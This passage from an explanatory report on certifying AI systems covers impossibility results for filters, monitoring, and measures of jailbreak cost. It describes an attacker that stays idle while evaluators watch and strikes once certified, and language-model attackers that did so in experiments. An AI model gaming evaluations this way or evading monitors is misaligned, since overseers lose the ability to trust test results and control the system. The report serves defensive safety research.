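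Output filters have more information than prompt filters because they see the answer as well as the prompt, but Ball and colleagues prove that they can fail too. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and produces outputs that are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result matters only when harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

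These results bear on patching more directly than Vassilev's do. If the bank replaces its filter with a better one that is still much faster than the model, the theorem applies to the new filter too. So neither a break-fix cycle confined to filters nor a certificate based on them can give a general guarantee. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. The bank could also limit what the model's tools can do, an option the theorem leaves open.

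### Approving programs that an AI writes

Agents increasingly write and run their own code, so a gatekeeper may need to approve programs as well as prompts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that can read a program's code and must back every approval or refusal with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose the rule forbids a certain action. The gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until it happens, but it cannot confirm compliance this way, because the program might perform the action at the next step.

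Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that examines the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that every such number is the sum of two primes, is true. The program will pass any finite test that doesn't reach a counterexample, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture. More generally, a gatekeeper that could certify all safe programs and no others would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

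He also shows that any rulebook of n bits that never approves an unsafe program fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. That program searches for the rulebook's approval of itself and performs the forbidden action only if it finds it. Approving the program would therefore make it unsafe, so the rulebook can't approve it, and the program keeps searching without ever performing the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers. No certifier approved the program built for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

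The error in this theorem is refusing a safe program, whereas NIST warned about harmful prompts getting through. A gatekeeper that refuses everything is useless, but it commits no security error under this theorem. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a related paper on policies for a language model's outputs, also uses the halting problem, and treats bounded outputs, average error and restricted programs separately. These separate cases matter because a real system's outputs are always bounded.

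A time limit makes Pérez-Acle's problem solvable. If a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and observe what it does. But a check that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. An adversary can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check predicts. If the check finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, the prediction is wrong.

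This supports monitoring programs as they run over approving them beforehand, at least for code. If an attacker may have written a program, running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action takes about as much computing time as the fastest error-free inspection. For ordinary programs, a short test works well. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe ones, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. When he wrote programs specifically to defeat particular gatekeepers, every gatekeeper that didn't use the whole time budget failed.

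His results also give some support to certification. A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It can use a list of simple, recognisable forms that includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden, though it will then refuse some safe programs. The Linux operating system checks extensions to its core, known as eBPF programs, in roughly this way. The bank could likewise let its assistant run only a few fixed kinds of query.

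How firmly an examiner can certify compliance also depends on how the requirement is worded. "Record the request before opening an account" has a finite proof of compliance, because once the program has made the record, nothing it does later can change that. No such proof covers every program for "Never reveal another customer's balance," and a system that meets the first requirement may still reveal a balance.

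### An attacker who waits for the certificate

In Singh's result, an evaluator watches a system do a series of tasks and records whether each one ends in a harmful event. At some point the evaluator issues a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and stops watching. An attacker can already interfere with the system, for example by altering what it reads. The attacker learns of the certificate before its next move and keeps its access afterwards. The result does not depend on undecidable statements or cryptography.

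Because the attacker does nothing during the assessment, everything the evaluator sees has the same probabilities as it would if nobody were attacking the system. The evaluator therefore can't detect the attacker, even if it is clever, adapts its tests as it goes, and keeps its random choices secret. Singh compares this strategy to the devices that some carmakers installed to reduce emissions during official tests.

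The expected damage depends on four quantities:

- H is the number of tasks that the system does, without inspection, after it gets its certificate.
- v is the probability of a harmful event on each of those tasks when the attacker is active.
- p is the probability of a harmful event on each task when nobody is attacking.
- γ is the largest acceptable chance that the evaluator will fail to certify a system that nobody is attacking.

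Because the waiting attacker leaves no trace, the evaluator certifies the attacked system as often as it would certify a clean one, which is at least 1 − γ of the time. After that, each task adds v − p harmful events on average to what would have happened anyway. Over H tasks this comes to H(v − p). Multiplying by the chance of certification gives the bound:

expected extra harmful events ≥ H(v − p)(1 − γ)

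With H = 40, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and γ = 0.05, the result is 40 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 25.7. A certified system would have 9 harmful events in 40 tasks without an attacker and 36 with one.

The number of tests before certification doesn't appear in the formula. If the evaluator runs a thousand times as many tests, the attacker stays inactive for a thousand times as long. More testing supports a stronger claim only about how the system behaved during the test. Singh calculates that distinguishing an event rate of 45% from one of 46% takes about 23,000 trials on average, for a certifier that accepts clean systems 95% of the time and rarely passes bad ones.

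Certifying later helps only when the system has a fixed working life. Suppose a system will do 80 tasks in total, with the same v and p. If the evaluator certifies it after task 20, the attacker causes an average of 40.5 extra harmful events over the remaining 60 tasks. If the evaluator waits until task 60, the average falls to 13.5. When a certificate authorises a set number of further tasks, as most approvals in effect do, certifying later does not reduce the expected harm.

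The evaluator could also lower the bound by certifying fewer systems. An evaluator that certifies none permits no harm after certification, so Singh requires that clean systems have a minimum chance of passing. Ball and colleagues' requirement that a filter let ordinary prompts through serves the same purpose.

Making certification expire doesn't solve the problem. If examiners return every three months on dates the attacker knows, the attacker can stop before each visit and resume afterwards. The uninspected tasks between visits still add up to nearly H. Unannounced inspections would do better, and so would examiners reading the logs from the months between visits, because the attacker would no longer have a period that nobody inspects.

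Much depends on whether attackers would realistically stay inactive during testing. With jailbreaks and prompt injections, an attacker can do so without planning to. Someone who first takes an interest in the bank's assistant in February, for example, was inactive throughout the January tests. The stronger version of the assumption, in which the attacker is inside the system from the start, fits a compromised supplier or a tampered model.

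Testing before release can still reduce the damage by lowering v. A red team attacks the system, so it can find weaknesses that an evaluator who only watches would miss, and the developer can then fix them. If this reduced v from 0.9 to 0.3 in the example above, the bound would fall from 25.7 to about 2.9. If the bank's lookup tool can return only the logged-in customer's records, v is no higher than p for that threat, and the attacker gains nothing by waiting. So although the bound is a reason not to rely on a good test record, it is still useful to make the system harder to attack before release.

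### How the waiting attacker did in experiments

Singh tested the idea in two simulations, one of robots controlled by language models and one of an AI agent that handles banking tasks. In one robot trial, the attacker stayed inactive until certification, then became active at the next opportunity. The harmful event, a command that brought two robots closer together than a set distance, occurred in 34 of the 36 post-certification episodes that counted.

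The banking experiment isolates the attacker's effect better. Singh took 48 assessments that had ended in certification and continued each twice with the same four tasks, once with the attacker active and once without. The active attacker caused 96 security violations in 192 tasks, while the 191 tasks completed without the attacker had none. One task without the attacker timed out. Even if it counts as a violation, the attacker added an average of 1.98 violations per four-task run, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

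An evaluator might try to keep the attacker from learning when certification happens. To test this, Singh hid the certificate from a language-model attacker. Before each task, the attacker received only an unreliable hint, which indicated an assessment 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, the attacker estimated a 0.07 probability that certification had already happened during the assessment and 0.74 after it. With random hints, the average estimates were 0.14 and 0.49.

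The real hints raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks after certification. This result is less certain than the others. If all the outcomes that Singh could not determine are counted against it, the increase shrinks to 0.28 and could be due to chance. However, a new set of trials with no missing outcomes showed an increase of 0.93. Keeping the certification date secret probably helps, but an attacker with even weak evidence of the date can recover part of the advantage.

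In another trial, a language model received the evaluation rules and the goal of causing harmful events, but no instructions about timing. It did nothing for the first two rounds, then attacked in every episode of the remaining three. Models in these trials miscounted and sometimes forgot that they had already obtained a certificate, so they did worse than the ideal attacker in the theorem.

### What revocable monitoring guarantees

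Singh instead proposes recording harmful events after release and withdrawing permission when there are too many. The evaluator sets a reference rate, p₀, which should be at least as high as the normal rate p. After each task, the monitor calculates how many times better the record so far fits each of a range of higher rates than it fits p₀, then averages these ratios. If the average reaches 1/α, where α is an acceptable rate of false alarms, the system stops permanently. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20.

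The monitor comes with two guarantees. If nobody is attacking and the chance of a harmful event never exceeds p₀, the probability of a false alarm over the whole period is at most α. And for periods of at least eight tasks, whatever the attacker does, the number of harmful events above the reference rate is at most:

√(½ × H × (ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

The second guarantee holds for every sequence of events, even if the attacker knows the rule and can see the monitor's current number. For H = 40, p₀ = 0.225 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 13.3 extra events. Without monitoring, an attacker with the earlier v of 0.9 would cause 27 extra events on average after the system was certified. The advantage of monitoring grows with time, because the limit rises roughly with the square root of H, while unmonitored harm rises in proportion to H. Over 10,000 tasks, the limit is about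 257 extra events, compared with 6,750 without monitoring.

The monitor has to look for a range of higher rates. If it looks for only one, an attacker can stay slightly below the rate that triggers it and cause harm indefinitely. Singh calculated that over 100 tasks in one of the robot settings, an ideal attacker could cause 35.2 events above the reference rate against a monitor that looked for a single rate, and 13.7 against the one that looked for many.

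In a live test with the banking agent, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current number. Over 48 runs, each with 24 task opportunities, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run. The monitor shut down 45 of the 48 runs. It raised no false alarms in another 48 runs without an active attack.

Because of shutdowns, the agent completed an average of only 12.21 tasks instead of 24, and this accounts for most of the improvement. Without monitoring, half of the tasks ended in a violation. At that rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The other 2.3 came from a lower rate of violations while the agent was running, presumably because the attacker sometimes held back to avoid an alarm. The bank's customers would be safer largely because the assistant was switched off half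 the time.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a simulation. Someone has to record correctly whether each task ended in harm. The bank can check whether a payment went to the wrong account, but it may not recognise a subtle leak, and an operator watching for dangerous answers has to make a judgement each time. The reference rate must also be accurate. If the bank sets p₀ at 22.5% when the true rate is 10%, an attacker can cause 12 or 13 extra events in 100 tasks without exceeding the reference rate. The monitor also counts all events equally, regardless of severity, so it is of little use when the first one is catastrophic.

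Singh's result therefore supports part of the monitor-and-update model. It shows the value of continued observation combined with the power to stop a system, which a renewable certificate could also provide. It doesn't show that updating works, because his monitor shuts the system down permanently instead of repairing it. If the bank patches its assistant after an alarm and restarts it with the monitor reset, the limit on extra harm resets too, so five restarts with 40 tasks each could allow up to 66 extra harmful events in all. The restarts are justified only if each patch lowers v, which the bank could know only by measuring how much harder the assistant had become to attack.

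## How the cost of an attack is measured

Before the bank restarts its patched assistant, someone should check that the next attack will take more effort than the last one, which requires a way to measure effort. Computer scientists have wanted such a measure since at least the 1970s. They now have several for AI systems, but these can give quite different impressions of how hard the same model is to attack.

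### From work factor to cost to break

The older term for attacker cost is *work factor*. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, discussed it alongside their design principles for secure computers. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, they considered work factor a familiar idea from physical security that applied only "imperfectly" to computers.

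The time an attack will take can be calculated when the attacker has to search through a known number of possibilities. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values, so a program that tries 1,000 a second will find it in under eight minutes. Each extra letter makes the search 26 times longer. But an attacker who finds a mistake in the program that checks passwords can skip the search, and nobody can calculate how long it takes to find an unknown mistake. Finding a jailbreak is usually more like finding such a mistake than like guessing a password.

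In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) also proposed measuring this kind of effort, defining a system's *cost to break* as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability." This is a demanding standard because it counts only the attacker who could break the system at the lowest cost. If a student would need six months and an expert would need an afternoon, the cost to break is the price of the expert's time.

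Schechter wanted the measure to help buyers, who couldn't tell which products were more secure, so developers earned little by improving security. With a figure in dollars, a buyer could compare a product's cost to break with the value of what it protects. In Schechter's example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. He added that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak allows an attacker to spread the cost in this way.

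### What a success rate leaves out

Most studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate instead of a cost. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) gives the example of two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times as many attempts to break.

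The limit on attempts can also change how safe a model looks. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of working, an attack succeeds 40% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% of the time within 100, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

Attempts also differ in how much effort they take. An attacker might paste in a prompt from a public forum, or might run thousands of calculations to produce a single prompt. A success rate counts each as one attempt. Researchers have therefore tried to measure effort more directly, by counting expert hours, dollars or computation. Some also measure how much jailbreaking a model worsens its answers.

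### Expert time

The simplest approach is to give a model to an expert and time the search for a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

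These two figures cover different kinds of work. The expert broke the first model with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes include finding and applying it but not inventing it. The second model required a new attack, and the seven hours include developing it. Another person could presumably then apply that attack in minutes, unless the developer had patched it. The 40-fold rise is an improvement for defenders, but part of it would disappear if someone published the new attack.

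Expert time also varies greatly with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A certificate that gave a single time for a whole model could easily mislead a buyer.

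More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. Using data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort developers put into building and testing safeguards.

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the attacker, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its staff to develop a similar attack. Measuring in hours also leaves out pay and equipment. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, the two attacks would cost about $33 and $1,400 in labour, both small sums for anyone planning a serious crime. The institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real danger, because the answers may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use them.

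Expert time is harder to interpret when software searches for the attack. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert could start such a program and leave it running, so a fair comparison would have to include the program's queries and computing as well as the expert's time.

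More recent tests suggest that experts can still break some leading models quickly. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's documentation. Some took hours to develop, and they worked on long tasks in which the model used tools. These results don't show that safeguards have stopped improving since the seven-hour test, because that test covered a different subject and shorter tasks.

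### Money

FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, published a leaderboard in July 2026 that estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they tested 1,000 picked at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

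They ran these combinations on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests from each domain. If it worked on at least four of the eight, they tried it on 24 requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

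Automated graders decided whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' decisions with human judgments on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes. The leaderboard may therefore overstate how hard some models are to break.

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 (about one in 16) were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 (about one in 56) were for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI divided the total spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks found, which gave an average cost per jailbreak of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These figures imply that it spent about $3,650 on the random search against Grok (63 × $58), or $3.65 per combination.

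Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, either at random or with the red-teamer's guidance, but one may still exist. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000), so the result rules out a rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average. If the true rate is lower, the search would take longer or never succeed. Timm and colleagues use this kind of calculation to estimate that the search would cost more than $14,200.

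That figure depends heavily on how long the testers searched. If they had tried 10,000 combinations and found nothing, the minimum number of tries would have been about ten times higher for the same model. Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 both have a figure of more than $14,200 for biology because the random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain for either model. The matching figures don't show that the two models are equally secure there.

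### A more careful price

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to find the first one. Roughly, they calculate:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before success × attempts per combination

The imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the rest on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to tell fairly reliably whether a combination works 75% of the time or 85%. If one combination in ten passes the first check, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination (8 + 0.1 × 95). Timm and colleagues also raise the estimated cost when the successful jailbreaks are close variations on one idea, since a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten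 separate weaknesses.

This gives the following prices:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

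Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if breaking it costs less than $500, moderate if it costs $500 to $5,000, and strong if it costs more. On this scale, Grok 4.5's safeguards are weak in every domain except biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro's are also weak outside biology, except in cyber, where they are moderate.

The choice of method can change these labels. If the attacker skips the quick check and tests every combination on 103 requests, the median price across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini, which puts both medians in the moderate band. The models stay in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the leaderboard's ranking is more reliable than its prices.

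The order of the domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that Grok's weakest domain is cyber, based on a simple average of $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search broke Grok. This is possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, which lowers the average but doesn't help an attacker find the first one. A developer deciding which domain to fix first should look at both figures.

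### What FAR.AI's price leaves out

The price is calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. It excludes the cost of building a similar tool or searching by hand, and of any accounts lost if the developer noticed so many harmful requests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI cautions that its figures reflect the difficulty of the search and are not market prices.

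Skill makes the search much shorter. The red-teamer's 500 combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (77%, compared with 6.3% for the random search) and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (46%, compared with 1.8%). The red-teamer didn't tailor the combinations to either model, so a specialist who did might succeed even more often. The published prices don't account for the benefit of this experience or for the red-teamer's pay.

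Timm and colleagues also leave out adaptive methods, which revise an attack after seeing how the model responds. They can be especially effective against well-defended models, but were too expensive to run across so many combinations and requests. Gleave has said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

The tests also cover only direct conversations with a model. The bank couldn't use them to estimate how hard it is to get another customer's balance from its assistant, because that depends mostly on the lookup tool.

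### A minimum standard

Despite these limits, a cheap and repeatable test can identify systems with poor safeguards. Timm and colleagues propose a Minimal Standard for developers. It calls for reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. They base it on defences that other developers already use, including input and output filters, monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers, and classifiers that examine its internal activity.

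A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the standard covers only some attacks and kinds of harm. But failing it is a strong reason to withhold approval, because it means the model can be broken by methods that competing models already resist. An examiner could therefore use the standard as an inexpensive first test and spend the rest of the budget on models that pass.

FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok shows that an update can make one kind of attack harder while others stay easy or become easier, so each version needs its own test. The red-teamer's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

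### Computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack requires rather than its dollar price, which changes whenever a provider changes its fees. For a model with N parameters (its learned numbers) that processes L tokens (pieces of text), a single pass takes about 2 × N × L operations. They add up the operations for running the target model, running any other model that helps write the attack, and judging the answers.

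They then define *compute to 50% risk*. Let R(λ) be the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within λ steps, and C(λ) the average number of operations spent per request by that point. The measure is the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) is at least 0.5. If the attack does not succeed on half the requests within the ten-step limit, the measure is infinite.

Ehghaghi and colleagues used this measure to test whether larger models are harder to attack. They compared the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a freely downloadable model. One compute-heavy attack adjusts a prompt through repeated calculations on the model's internal numbers. Its compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold, from 20 trillion operations on the small model to about 400 trillion on the large one. For an attack that needs much less computing, which puts the request into ready-made templates,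 the figure rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion.

An attacker who can choose will use the cheaper attack, so by Schechter's definition the larger model's cost to break rose no more than 2.8-fold, even though its developer could truthfully advertise a 20-fold improvement against the other attack. The success rates after ten steps partly reflect this difference, falling from 99% to 73% for the expensive attack but only from 99% to 94% for the template attack.

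Much of the 20-fold increase also comes from measuring an attack by the number of operations it takes. A model with 14 times as many parameters needs about 14 times as many operations for each pass, even if it is no better at resisting attacks. An attacker who runs the model on his own machine has to run those extra operations, but one who uses a hosted model pays the provider's fee, which may not rise in proportion to the model's size.

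The absolute costs are also small. One run of the expensive attack, covering 200 requests, took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor. That is at most three minutes per request, or five cents at a hypothetical rental price of $1 an hour. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the cost of attacking a leading commercial model could be very different. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't include attacks designed around particular defences, which would probably have lowered the costs.

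Safety training can increase the compute one attack needs and reduce the compute another needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The template attack needed slightly more compute to reach 50% risk on the safety-trained version, 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2 trillion. But the more compute-intensive attack, which had never reached 50% on the original, reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 trillion. The researchers think this happened because the training used harmful requests in ordinary language, while this attack produces strings of text unlike anything in that training. On the safety-trained version, the compute needed for the template attack also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment.

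The 50% threshold can hide a serious weakness. On one version of Tulu 3, an attack that uses another model to rewrite the prompt succeeded on 42% of requests within ten steps, yet its compute to 50% risk is infinite. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore also report how much an attack raises risk per unit of compute. By that measure, the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient on this model as the compute-intensive attack, which also had an infinite compute to 50% risk.

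An attacker may also do most of the computing on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then used them on the larger Qwen3-8B. The attacks worked on only 15% of requests, but they required no access to the larger model's internals.

### Quality lost

Even when a jailbreak works, the attacker may get a worse answer than the model would otherwise give if the model has to read a coded message or play a complicated role. Researchers call this loss the *jailbreak tax*. A high tax would protect people even when the safeguards fail, because a would-be poisoner, for example, would get unreliable instructions.

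In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models multiple-choice tests, mainly in biology. The test questions are not harmful requests, so the researchers could also ask them without a jailbreak and compare the scores. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

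When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. More capable models were better at decoding disguised questions, so they could answer them more easily. Jailbreaking therefore reduces performance least in the models that can do the most harm, which is bad for defenders.

The loss was larger on tests that require reasoning than on tests of recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. Small losses could also compound over a long task. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten 35% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, to about 83%, the model completes all ten 16% of the time. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, Zhu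 and colleagues found an average loss of 40%.

But an attacker doesn't have to use an average jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced the scores of Opus 4.6 by 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's filters between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the attack that evaded the filters better didn't reduce the quality of answers any further. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers meaningfully worse when arguing that a leading model is safe.

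This measure leaves out the effort of finding the jailbreak. An attack that takes a year to develop may reduce quality by 2%, while one that takes a minute reduces it by 30%. Multiple-choice tests are also an imperfect substitute for a real project, in which someone has to carry out the instructions in a laboratory and notice when they are wrong.

### Bounties and exploit prices

Markets provide another kind of evidence, because people buy and sell information about weaknesses. Companies pay rewards, or bounties, to researchers who report flaws. Gleave notes that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Brokers also buy flaws in ordinary software. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner.

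Schechter explained how a reward can set limits on a system's cost to break. Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a working attack on a product and someone supplies one. A criminal could have bought the attack for the same price, so the cost to break was at most $10,000, and probably lower because the seller wanted a profit. If the finder spent two hours on the attack, the payment is a very poor estimate of the effort.

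Getting a lower limit is harder. The company has to offer a fixed reward for every new weakness, repair each one, and continue until the reports stop. It can then argue that nobody can find another weakness for less than the reward, because anyone able to do so would have claimed the money. RSA, a company that sold encryption, offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys, and Schechter considered this a reassuring lower limit.

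This reasoning assumes that everyone able to find a weakness knows about the reward and would rather claim it than use the weakness. An intelligence service would probably rather use the weakness. Schechter's method also assumes that reports eventually stop, which may never happen with jailbreaks if each patch leaves similar prompts that still work. An unclaimed reward for a universal jailbreak is therefore encouraging but weak evidence, especially if the programme admits only a few researchers.

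Even when someone wins a reward, it is unclear whose effort to count. Suppose 50 people each spend 40 hours trying to win $25,000, and one succeeds. The winner earned $625 an hour, but the prize comes to $12.50 an hour across the group's 2,000 hours. An attacker who hired one of the 50 at random might pay for 40 hours and get nothing.

To find the price of a flaw without overpaying, Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time. Someone who could find a flaw cheaply might want to wait for a higher reward, but a competitor could report it first. The reward at which people start reporting flaws is a reasonable estimate of the cost of finding one, provided there are enough competitors. If only two or three people can break a model, each could wait with little risk of losing the reward.

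The price of an exploit depends on demand as well as effort. A buyer may pay $2.5 million because the exploit gives access to valuable phones, because the seller promises not to sell it to anyone else, or because few people are willing to sell. If the buyer's budget doubled, the price might rise even though the flaw was no harder to find.

### Why the real cost may be lower

All these measurements depend on the attacks that someone thought of trying. Let A be the set of all possible attacks on a system, T the smaller set that the testers tried, and c(a) the expected cost of attack a. Since T is part of A:

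lowest c(a) in A ≤ lowest c(a) in T

A measured cost is an upper bound on the cost to break a model, for an attacker with the same skills and tools as the testers. Someone without those tools may have to spend more. A better attack can suddenly lower the figure, even if the model hasn't changed. Chance can also distort a single measurement, since an expert who succeeds in seven hours might have been lucky.

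FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound only on the cost of a random search through FAR.AI's own combinations. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of red teaming before launch, some within hours. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's later result, because OpenAI patched the specific attacks reported to it, but UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes against those two models, which blocked nearly all attempts that only disguised a request in a fixed way.

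An examiner could still set a time threshold in a renewable certificate, as long as the rule treats success and failure differently. Suppose approval ends if a universal jailbreak can be found in less than 100 hours. If a tester finds one in 80 hours and can show that the time wasn't luck, the examiner has good grounds to withdraw approval. If testers work for 100 hours and find nothing, the examiner knows only that those people failed with the methods they had. The certificate should state who the testers were, which attacks and subjects they covered, and when they stopped, because the next tester may have a better method.

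## Whether raising the cost stops attackers

A thief who knows that a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find will still pay for it if he expects to earn more than that. His earnings depend on how long the jailbreak keeps working and how many companies' systems it works on, so both belong in the calculation. An attack pays when:

g × d × n > c

Here g is the attacker's gain per day from each system, d is the number of days until someone detects the attack and patches the system, n is the number of systems the attack works on, and c is the cost of finding the attack.

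### A $5,000 jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak costs a fraudster $5,000 to find and earns him $500 a day on one company's model, perhaps by getting the model to write scam messages it would normally refuse to write. He needs ten days to recover the cost, so he loses money if the company patches the jailbreak sooner.

Monitoring and fast patching reduce the number of days an attack works. Hardening the model raises the attacker's cost, and if it doubles that cost to $10,000, the company has 20 days to respond before the attacker breaks even. Limiting how many messages one account can generate might cut the attacker's gain to $100 a day, which would give the company 50 days even at the original cost of $5,000.

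If the jailbreak also works on two other companies' models, it earns the fraudster $1,500 a day and pays for itself in three days and eight hours. His income depends on the total number of days it works across all three companies, so they don't have to patch at the same time. If two of them patch after one day and the third takes a week, he collects nine days' income, or $4,500, and loses money. If the third takes eleven days, he makes a profit however quickly the others patch. The faster companies can help by telling the slow one what they found. Vassilev warned in NIST's announcement that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it.

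Deterrence also depends on what the attacker expects. A fraudster who thinks the company will take a month to respond will pay the $5,000 even if the company patches in two days. He loses money, but the company's speed doesn't deter him, and people still receive scam messages for two days.

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, count uses of a flaw instead of days. Their "serial thief" uses one unreported flaw to rob one organisation after another, and each theft may expose the flaw and lead to a patch. If there is an unlimited supply of similar victims, the flaw is worth this much to the thief:

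(s × L − k × F) / e

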